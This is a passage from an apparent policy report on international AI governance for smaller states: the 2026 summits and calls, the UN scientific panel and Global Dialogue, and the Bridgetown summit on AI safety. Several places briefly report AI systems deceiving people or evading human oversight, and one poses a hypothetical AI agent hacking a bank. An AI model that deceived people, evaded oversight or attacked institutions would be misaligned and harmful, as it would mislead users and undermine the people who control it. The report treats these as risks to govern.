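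Research ICT Africa acknowledged that the declaration had wider support than earlier ones and came from a more representative group. It found the commitments "minimal and operationally thin", with little on who would pay for the infrastructure that poorer countries lack. It also regretted that the summit had produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas earlier summits had led to safety institutes and the environmental coalition. This is a fair test, because institutes and coalitions have staff and members who keep working after a summit ends.

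The institute also criticised the earlier summits, arguing that international safety talks often focus on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. India's change of subject did not solve this problem, because a declaration that omits risk altogether also omits those harms.

Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a side session that produced some of the most practical advice for smaller states. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that small states cannot dictate rules for AI systems built elsewhere, but they can turn scientific findings into policy and test whether it works. She compared this to aviation, where regulators settle the safe distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research and simulation. Malaysia's digital minister,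 Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank suggested that poorer countries join large technology companies in red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Malaysia took part in this discussion without signing the declaration, so a government could benefit from the week whether or not it signed.

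#### Trade show or open door

The sharpest criticism of the summits is that they have turned into trade shows. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, on behalf of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes technology companies. They saw the lasting image of the New Delhi summit as India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, holding hands with the heads of mostly American technology companies. Policymakers whom Nolan interviewed had a similar impression and said the shift from governance to commerce began at the Paris summit.

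Yet Hickok and colleagues also write that India involved outsiders by setting up working groups and expert groups before the summit, putting sessions by civil society organisations in the main programme, and accrediting events that other bodies organised. Hickok and colleagues' own side event drew more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. Britain had given civil society groups little room at Bletchley Park, and France had restricted entry to the main summit.

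Hickok and colleagues doubt that this access brought influence. They write that its terms "weren't negotiated; they were granted", which means another host can withdraw them. The organisers also kept civil society out on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were in the hall. The crowds may have made it harder for different groups to mix. Delegates told Davison that the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, and Priya Vora of the Digital Impact Alliance thought the excitement had reinforced some existing silos.

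The more serious criticism is that the summits have no permanent secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no system for checking whether participants kept the promises they made at the previous summit. Large governments have enough diplomats to follow such a process anyway, but a small ministry has to start again each year with a new host and a new theme.

### Whether wider membership weakened the safety wording

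The table gives the wording on frontier risk and the number of states that signed, and shows whether the United States and China were among them.

| Summit text | States | United States | China | Wording on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight; thresholds for severe risk |
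| Paris, 2025 | 61 | Refused | Signed | "Safe" and "secure" in a list of aims |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | Signed | Signed | None |

The two summit texts with the most signatories are also the two weakest. Having more signatories may have contributed to this, since a text that 89 governments can all accept will probably be blander than one for 28. But four summits are a small sample, and other things changed besides the number of signatories.

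The Seoul statement is the best evidence against blaming developing countries for weak language on risk. Nine of them, including the Philippines, signed it, and it describes frontier risk in more detail than the other three summit statements. China's absence may have made the drafting easier, but China had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, so it did not oppose all strong language.

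The Paris summit is harder to explain. According to HRD, a British spokesperson complained that the declaration did not say enough about global governance, and Reuters quoted another as saying that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Britain, at least, was therefore not withholding its signature to get a weaker text. The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. If France softened the wording to win American support, it failed. The simpler explanation is that France wanted a summit about investment and access.

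At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and added that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem". The United States and China both supported the summit's declaration, which came out the next day. The United States would hardly have signed the Seoul paragraphs on thresholds by then, even if only 28 countries had attended.

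The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February whose security paragraph matches the final version word for word. The drafters had therefore settled that paragraph at least eight days before the summit's main sessions, so it was not weakened by the many countries attending in New Delhi. The drafters may have been guessing what the United States and China would accept, or India may have wanted a text about development. Both explanations seem likelier than objections from states such as Fiji or Senegal, which had little power to insist on anything.

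### The narrower calls of 2026

Governments that wanted stronger language began to gather signatures outside the summits. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a statement asking for three things, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full:

1. Companies should test models before release, as a mandatory step, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
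2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

The third request takes up the idea of thresholds from Seoul and adds a body to act on them. The second meets a need of countries that cannot test frontier models themselves. It appears beside the demand for control of the most powerful systems, so the authors evidently saw no need to choose between safety and development.

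Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call at the start. Five of the 20 are developing countries: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye had not signed the less demanding text in New Delhi. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the first signatories. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call.

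The Philippines was not among the first signatories. Its closeness to the United States does not necessarily explain this, since American allies such as Australia, Canada and Germany signed. The statement remained open to other leaders, and signing it requires little more than a government's decision.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. This weakens it, because nearly all frontier models come from companies in those countries. Kenya and South Africa can ask for mandatory testing, but the American and Chinese governments would have to impose it. Still, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that November's UN summit in Barbados had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Participants there urged support for keeping frontier models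 under human control, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

France instead brought in the companies. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. Teige (2026) adds in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn each other of serious incidents.

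Canada, Finland and the Netherlands were among the governments that joined France. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a wish for AI that is "widely available to all". The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes on to state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call has no means of enforcement. Even so, a promise from OpenAI to share warnings could protect people in Manila as well as in Paris if the warnings also reach governments outside the group.

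### The Manchester Compact and the next summit

Britain did not join the Norwegian and Finnish call and was planning its own agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI deal during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

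The G20 has an advantage over the group behind the September call because its members include the United States, China, France, Japan and India. If they accepted a compact, the governments that matter most would risk their reputations by breaking it. But the United States would have to agree to the compact, which could reduce it to something like the New Delhi text.

The Philippines does not belong to the G20, and Indonesia is the only member from Southeast Asia. Host countries usually invite the chair of ASEAN as a guest, but the Philippines' term as chair ends at the end of 2026. The Philippines would therefore have to work through Indonesia, whichever country speaks for ASEAN in 2027, or Britain. If the compact is later opened to other states, the Philippines could sign it, but would probably not have helped draft it.

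Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit. Both are rich countries. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer researchers and campaigners from poorer countries will get to Geneva than to New Delhi, and that the next hosts may drop the subjects India put first.

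## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN's scientific panel on AI describes the evidence, and governments discuss it each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding decisions. But unlike the AI summits, both have a written mandate and support from UN staff. This helps ministries that are too small to start again each time a new country hosts a summit.

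### How governments set up the panel

World leaders agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details almost a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. They review existing research and publish one report a year, plus thematic briefs, such as one on capacity and languages. They may inform policy but may not recommend it. The panel's mandate covers only civilian AI, so it excludes AI in armed conflict. In 2024, the UN's advisory body had listed that subject among those the major initiatives neglected.

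Experts could apply for the panel through an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. One United Nations (2025) draft of the resolution from June 2025 did not mention geography in its founding paragraph. Another United Nations draft from the same month included the words "balanced geographic representation" in that paragraph, and they stayed in the final text.

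On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's account includes no explanation from either.

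Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The General Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov alone.

Despite American opposition, two of the panel's members are US citizens, and eight, including Maria Ressa of the Philippines, have posts at American universities.

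### Who the members are

The table groups the panel's members by nationality, using World Bank income classes as of February 2026, and compares them with the countries that nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report.

| Income class | UN panel members | Countries with a UN panel member | Countries nominating to the safety report's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
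| High | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| Upper-middle | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Lower-middle | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclassified (Ethiopia) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The World Bank classified Ethiopia as a low-income country until 2025, when it left the country unclassified. If Ethiopia counts as a developing country, 16 of the 37 countries represented on the UN panel (43%) are developing, compared with 38% for the safety report. This is a small improvement for a body whose founding text calls for geographic balance, and still well below parity, since about 60% of the world's economies are developing.

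The UN panel differs from the safety report more in which countries are represented than in the share from developing countries. Nine developing countries have a national on the UN panel but cannot nominate anyone to the safety report: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Africa has eight members on the panel, compared with three nominees for the safety report. Southeast Asia has only two members, Ressa and AI Singapore's Leslie Teo, and Indonesia, the region's largest country, has none.

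The members' role also differs: all 40 are authors, whereas the safety report's nominees only comment on drafts.

Counting members by nationality overstates how many work in developing countries. The United Nations lists four of the 17 members from developing countries with only a university post in a rich country: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal (Princeton), Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt (ETH Zürich), Hoda Heidari of Iran (Carnegie Mellon) and Rita Orji of Nigeria (Dalhousie, in Canada). They may know conditions at home very well, but they are less likely than members who work in developing countries to have dealt recently with a ministry that has no budget for testing AI.

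### The dispute over a link to governments

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, he describes a dispute over how independent the panel should be. The bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for governments to influence the panel.

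The bloc asked for a much smaller role than governments have at the climate panel, the IPCC, where they help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. The equivalent body for biodiversity works similarly. In Oweke's account, the developing countries did not ask to approve the AI panel's text.

Government approval makes a scientific report harder to ignore, because governments cannot easily dismiss wording they have accepted. But the process is slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and a biodiversity cycle about three. An AI panel that started when ChatGPT came out and followed the IPCC's schedule would still be working on its first report. Oweke writes that approval at the IPCC has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

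The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. According to the UN transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. Parts of the report show signs of haste. The executive summary describes "over 60% of jobs in 2018" as new since 1945, without naming a country. In the body of the report, the figure is about 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding applies only to the United States. A minister who read only the summary could mistake a US statistic for a global one.

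The panel is independent of governments, but companies and donors could still influence it. Governments largely agreed that large technology companies should have no influence over the panel, but four of its members work mainly for American ones: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The panel's listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties make the panel's disclosure rules more important, though they do not prove that anyone changed a finding.

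Governments also tried to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donations. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on many agencies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with rapporteurs from several other agencies. Three editors from the United Nations University answer to the panel on the content of its texts.

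The developing countries got some of what they wanted. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The co-chairs appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its session beginning in September 2027. Governments could therefore act together to change the panel's mandate or end it, although they cannot change the text of its reports.

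A stronger link might not have helped smaller states much, because the United States and China could have used it too, and they have far more diplomats and specialists to follow a drafting process. But the bloc had a good reason to want one, since the panel can review only existing research and governments may know about unstudied harms in their countries. Without a link, they have to hope that one of the 40 members knows about these harms.

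The resolution also leaves the panel's working methods almost entirely open. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. In February, Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. In the Preliminary Report, the members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, and no member has to endorse every point. The Preliminary Report names no dissenters, whereas members of the safety report's advisory panel can have a dissent recorded, at least under the 2024 rules.

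### The Preliminary Report

The report's official web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
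- management, governance and reliability

The UN panel's report is much broader than the 2026 safety report. It brings back bias, privacy and the environment, which Bengio and colleagues had left to others. The division of labour they described has therefore worked so far, though the UN panel treats each subject much more briefly. The executive summary is available in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French.

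The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that very few countries build and host AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries 10%. Companies made 91% of the notable models, so they make many decisions about training data, safeguards and access.

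The panel's main point about inequality is that countries need more than access to AI. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can use AI widely but have little control over the technology's standards and safeguards, and its supplier may be able to cut off its access. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel considers ways to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, such as regional safety institutes and coalitions that pool money, data and computing power.

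Another option is to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot revoke access. But users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. A smaller state that chooses these models for independence takes on safety work that a foreign company would otherwise do, however imperfectly.

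The panel also finds that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. The findings conflict even among rich countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel warns that policy based on such studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

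Evidence on benefits is more varied. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical support tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. In both cases the technology depended on local services or language support, which a country has to pay for separately.

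#### What developing countries had asked for

Three months before the report came out, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) set out what developing countries needed from it. Danish works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The paper's list included an estimate of how much value AI companies extract from poorer countries' data, and an assessment of whether AI makes money by replacing workers or by making them more productive. Danish also wanted a map of the overlapping forums on AI governance, to show whose priorities they reflect.

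The panel partly met these requests. It says it is unresolved who captures the gains from AI, but offers no estimate for data. It names many of the forums, from the summits to standards bodies, and calls them "thematic, partial and ad hoc", but does not analyse how well each serves developing countries. The panel had four months, which was too short to do much more. Danish also hoped for guidance on technology transfer and building domestic capacity, which may be hard to give without recommending policies.

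#### What the co-chairs stressed

At the launch, Ressa's three main points were that progress in AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. She also said scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence.

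Yoshua Bengio said that there are still no technical guarantees that AI systems will follow instructions, and that there is growing evidence that they sometimes deceive people. He also expected the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" to grow as AI becomes more capable. He therefore sees concentrated power as a danger from advanced AI as well as a question of fairness.

A journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Without recommendations, however, a government that lacks its own specialists receives a long list of problems and has to work out which to tackle first.

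The panel's warnings about frontier AI draw partly on the 2026 safety report, which the panel cites repeatedly, including on deception and the lack of evidence available to policymakers. Bengio also leads both groups. Agreement between the two reports on these subjects is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

### The argument over the definition of AI

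In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to how the panel defines AI. In the panel's report, AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience represented by data. Salvaggio compares this with three earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems designed to operate with some autonomy, but its 2023 definition dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

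According to Salvaggio, this wording draws attention to what an AI system does and away from the people who built it to do so, as if AI came from nowhere. Governments that adopt the wording may, he argues, end up with laws that neglect developers' responsibility. He blames Bengio's concern with existential risk in particular, and thinks that warnings about powerful machines serve as advertising for the companies that build the machines.

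Parts of the report are hard to reconcile with this criticism. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Elsewhere the panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and describes companies' decisions about safeguards and release. At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio also said that technology is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

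Still, Salvaggio has a point about the definition, which legislators are most likely to copy. An official in Manila drafting a bill would do better to use a definition from the AI Act, or to add a sentence on who is responsible, than to copy the panel's wording unchanged. The panel can easily fix the definition, since it calls the report preliminary and plans to revise it.

### What Ressa's post gives the Philippines

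Ressa's post gives the Philippines no formal advantage. Like all the members, she has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The Philippine government cannot ask her to add a paragraph, and she has no duty to brief it. When the co-chairs appear before the General Assembly, Philippine diplomats can question them on the same terms as other countries' diplomats. A member from Brazil or Uganda would have met the requirement for a co-chair from a developing country just as well.

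The post is more useful in practice, because Ressa helps to choose what the panel emphasises. She has spent years studying how online lies affect a society, with the Philippines as a main example. The report has a section on how AI can "erode the shared reality", and she often uses the phrase "shared reality", including at the launch. Other members study the same subject, so she may not be responsible for the section. But this is better evidence of influence than any available for the Philippine member of the safety report's panel.

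Despite this influence, the report uses cases from India, Kenya, Rwanda and Türkiye but none from the Philippines. At the launch, Ressa gave a Philippine example herself, saying that a lie told a million times becomes a fact and that she had lived through it. Future reports could include such cases if someone publishes research for the panel to review.

Ressa's post therefore differs from the seat on the safety report's panel. She helps to write the text and can reach a large audience, but she has no official role in Manila. The Philippines is one of only seven developing countries with someone in each group. Its government could use this to compare what the two groups say about disinformation or fraud, but it would have to arrange the comparison itself.

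### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a larger AI conference run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Under the resolution, each Dialogue lasts up to two days and has a plenary with ministers and other participants, a presentation of the panel's report, and thematic discussions. El Salvador and Estonia were the first co-chairs, under a rule that pairs a developing country with a developed one.

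The thematic discussions covered opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. A government and an outside organisation co-chaired each discussion, and states could register to speak. The organisers planned to run up to two discussions at once, so a country that sent only one official might have had to choose between a discussion on safety and one on the problems of poorer countries.

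Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, the first being safety. As UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports, he argued that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share ways of testing AI and judging its risks, and settle who is responsible for what. This is an argument for a mild form of international alignment, and it holds only where the shared tests apply. A system that passes an English-language test in London may still be unsafe in Cebuano when it is sold in the Philippines.

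#### An outcome without a declaration

The resolution provides for only one formal outcome from the Geneva meeting, a summary by the co-chairs, so governments did not have to negotiate a declaration. This spared smaller states from arguing over wording with great powers, and the United States could not weaken the text by threatening not to sign. But the summary creates no commitments. After the meeting, Guterres said that the next phase must turn commitments into practical support (UN News, 2026).

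The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should matter more than the first because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact. A smaller state that wants something specific, such as shared testing facilities, has a few months to find allies and prepare its case.

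#### How many countries had been left out

The Dialogue's supporters present it as a remedy for exclusion and can cite two figures on the extent of the problem. One, attributed to Guterres, is that 111 countries had never joined a discussion on AI. The other, which the panel takes from the UN's trade and development agency, is that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The advisory body gave the same total in September 2024, and the panel's figure almost certainly comes from the same count of seven initiatives.

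The advisory body left out regional and UN texts, so neither figure means that these countries had never discussed AI. In Geneva, the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, pointed out that all 194 of its member states had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. The figure of 118 also predates the New Delhi summit, so it does not describe the situation in July 2026.

#### What developing countries said

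Speakers from poorer countries talked at least as much about using AI as about its dangers. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Lacina Koné of Smart Africa as saying that people want better jobs, health care and schools rather than better AI. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab in India pointed to a lack of "oversight capacity". Developing countries needed help with evaluation, procurement standards and incident reporting, which are practical parts of AI safety even when speakers describe them as development issues.

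Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the safety discussion. She said that effective governance required a way to connect different approaches through shared standards and evidence, rather than uniformity. Costa Rica is now a high-income country, but like other smaller states, it has reason to want rules that allow for local differences.

In the session on divides, transcribed in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said that the government had given students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. He said that an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI provided each public-school student with a free AI tutor, and that an online medical service had handled 1.6 million consultations in six months. He also admitted that some students in mountainous areas with poor connections had used their new laptops to play solitaire.

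El Salvador's programme shows how hard the panel's advice on dependence is to follow. Few ministers of a small country would refuse a tutor for every student that they didn't have to pay to develop. But El Salvador's schools now rely on two American companies, Google and xAI, and the government may have little say if either changes its product or terms. In the same session, a UN official who works on disaster risk warned countries against depending on technologies they cannot question, adapt or govern. Senegal's digital minister wanted every country to be able to adapt AI to its own priorities.

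Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that too many discussions of AI governance take place in Geneva. The Dialogue will alternate between Geneva and New York, which is unlikely to resolve her complaint. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries but doesn't guarantee any money, so the poorest governments may be entitled to attend but unable to afford it.

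Two Philippine contributions came from outside the government. Ressa presented the panel's findings with Bengio, and two Philippine groups ran a 90-minute online side event on 7 July, which people could join without travelling to Geneva. Newsbytes.PH's *PH-led DIWA Dialogue chosen as side event at Geneva AI confab* (2026) names the groups as the Philippine ICT Innovation Network and Digital Innovation for Women Advancement (DIWA). The event covered how women and rural communities could benefit from AI without exclusion, bias or other harm. The organisers warned that the benefits would not reach these groups, or small businesses outside the big cities, unless governments planned for it.

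## The Bridgetown summit on AI safety, hosted by Barbados

Barbados, a small island state that builds no frontier models, hosted a UN summit on AI safety in its capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley and UN Secretary-General António Guterres led it together. Mottley called for buyer countries to have the right to cut off an AI model in an emergency, a right that none of the four earlier summit declarations included. Guterres proposed that governments develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year.

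### Who came and what they discussed

The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It expected ministers from Norway and Finland, leaders of AI companies, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the UN scientific panel and Chinese experts. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, although it had voted against the panel in February. More than 250 people took part, according to Tan's Xinhua article *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). President Macron of France and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

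One of the two roundtables was about access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. The organisers left out military uses of AI, which the UN scientific panel's mandate also excludes. That omission may have made it easier for the United States and China to send people. Guterres raised the subject anyway, warning that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. He repeated his support for a ban on weapons that choose whom to kill.

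As at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the organisers did not plan a negotiated text. Mottley could therefore raise any issue without first getting Washington's agreement, but the attending governments did not have to agree to anything.

Hosting the summit also gave Barbados a platform to discuss climate change, which few AI meetings would have done. Climate change is probably a more pressing danger to a small island than frontier AI. The day before the summit, Guterres stood beside Mottley and lamented the collapse of the COP31 climate talks in Türkiye. allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026) reports that he called for climate finance and more support for vulnerable countries.

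Some Barbadians had different concerns about AI from the visiting experts. In Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), Robert Chase asks whether people should fear a future like the one in the *Terminator* films and answers "Maybe". Chase takes developers seriously when they say their own systems need safeguards, but writes that "my thoughts are closer to home".

### The proposed risk management framework

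Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, lists six parts. They are still headings more than rules, but each would have a fairly clear use:

1. **Shared safety measures** would be precautions that all countries expect, such as a reliable way to stop a system that misbehaves.
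2. **Common approaches to testing** would let officials in one country use results from another. Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and uniform terms, according to Tan.
3. **Safeguards and standards** would describe what a system needs before a hospital or bank can use it. A ministry could copy them into its purchasing rules.
4. **Basic transparency requirements** would cover what developers disclose. Guterres wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, as Xinhua reports.
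5. **Independent evaluation and oversight** would mean that someone other than the developer examines the most advanced models.
6. **Support for countries** would help governments without testers or computing power to put the other five parts into practice.

The common guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes already covers some of the second part. The UN could extend this kind of work from the network's ten members to all its own member states. The sixth part would make the framework usable in poorer countries, and is also the most expensive.

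Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. This fits Guterres's view that no single model suits every country. The Philippines, for example, could start with incident reports about bank fraud and evaluate frontier models once it has the staff. However, if each country picks the parts it likes, developers will face no common requirement and test results may not be comparable.

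Gill's description is hardest to reconcile with the fifth part. An outside evaluator needs access to a model, often before its release, and a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation cannot force a company to grant it. The governments with the most power over developers have shown little interest in compelling access internationally. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered leading executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted to slow AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Independent evaluation could therefore begin with the more willing companies, though they may not be the ones that most need it.

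#### The one-year deadline

The UN's account quotes Guterres as asking states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. The two accounts are compatible, but the first request is much easier to meet, since a government could claim to have done so after attending one meeting.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the work will fall to his successor, who may have other priorities. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the obvious place to take up the proposal, since its co-chairs already have to look for common understandings among governments. The subject does at least interest many leaders; Gill said 135 of them raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017.

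The framework also competes with Britain's Manchester Compact, which would cover some of the same ground. Britain wants to negotiate the compact through the G20, where Barbados and the Philippines have no seats. A UN framework would give both countries a say in the text. The G20 might get stronger promises from the countries where AI developers are based, so a smaller state could reasonably want both agreements.

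### Mottley's demands

Mottley complained that small states often get no say in rules that apply to them, allAfrica reports. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Tan, she also argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

Testing AI models on a country's own terms includes testing them in its languages. In a brief released the day before the summit, the UN scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. This matters in Barbados, where people speak an English-based creole alongside standard English.

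Mottley made her two more unusual demands in response to questions. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She added that the ability to stop "has to be a condition of the sale". She had not presented a worked-out proposal, and neither liability nor a cut-off appears in Xinhua's summaries of the summit's Call to Action.

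The hacked bank was hypothetical. Earlier in November, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reported that Barbadian regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI currently posed a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring of how the sector uses AI. Their finding does not rule out Mottley's worry, since an attack on one bank could ruin many of its customers without threatening the whole system.

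Liability would be difficult to enforce. A Barbadian court could order a foreign developer to pay, but the developer may have no property in Barbados to seize, and the bank would then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The bank would also have to show which model carried out the attack and whether the developer, the person who gave the agent its instructions, or both were at fault. Barbados could make enforcement easier by requiring companies that sell to its banks and ministries to carry insurance and appoint a local representative, but that would not help if the attacker were a customer in another country.

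### Whether a small country could get a cut-off

The answer depends on what the government wants to cut off. A switch could do at least three jobs, and Barbados has much more power over the first than over the third.

| What the government wants to stop | Who has to act | Could Barbados get this alone? |
|---|---|---|
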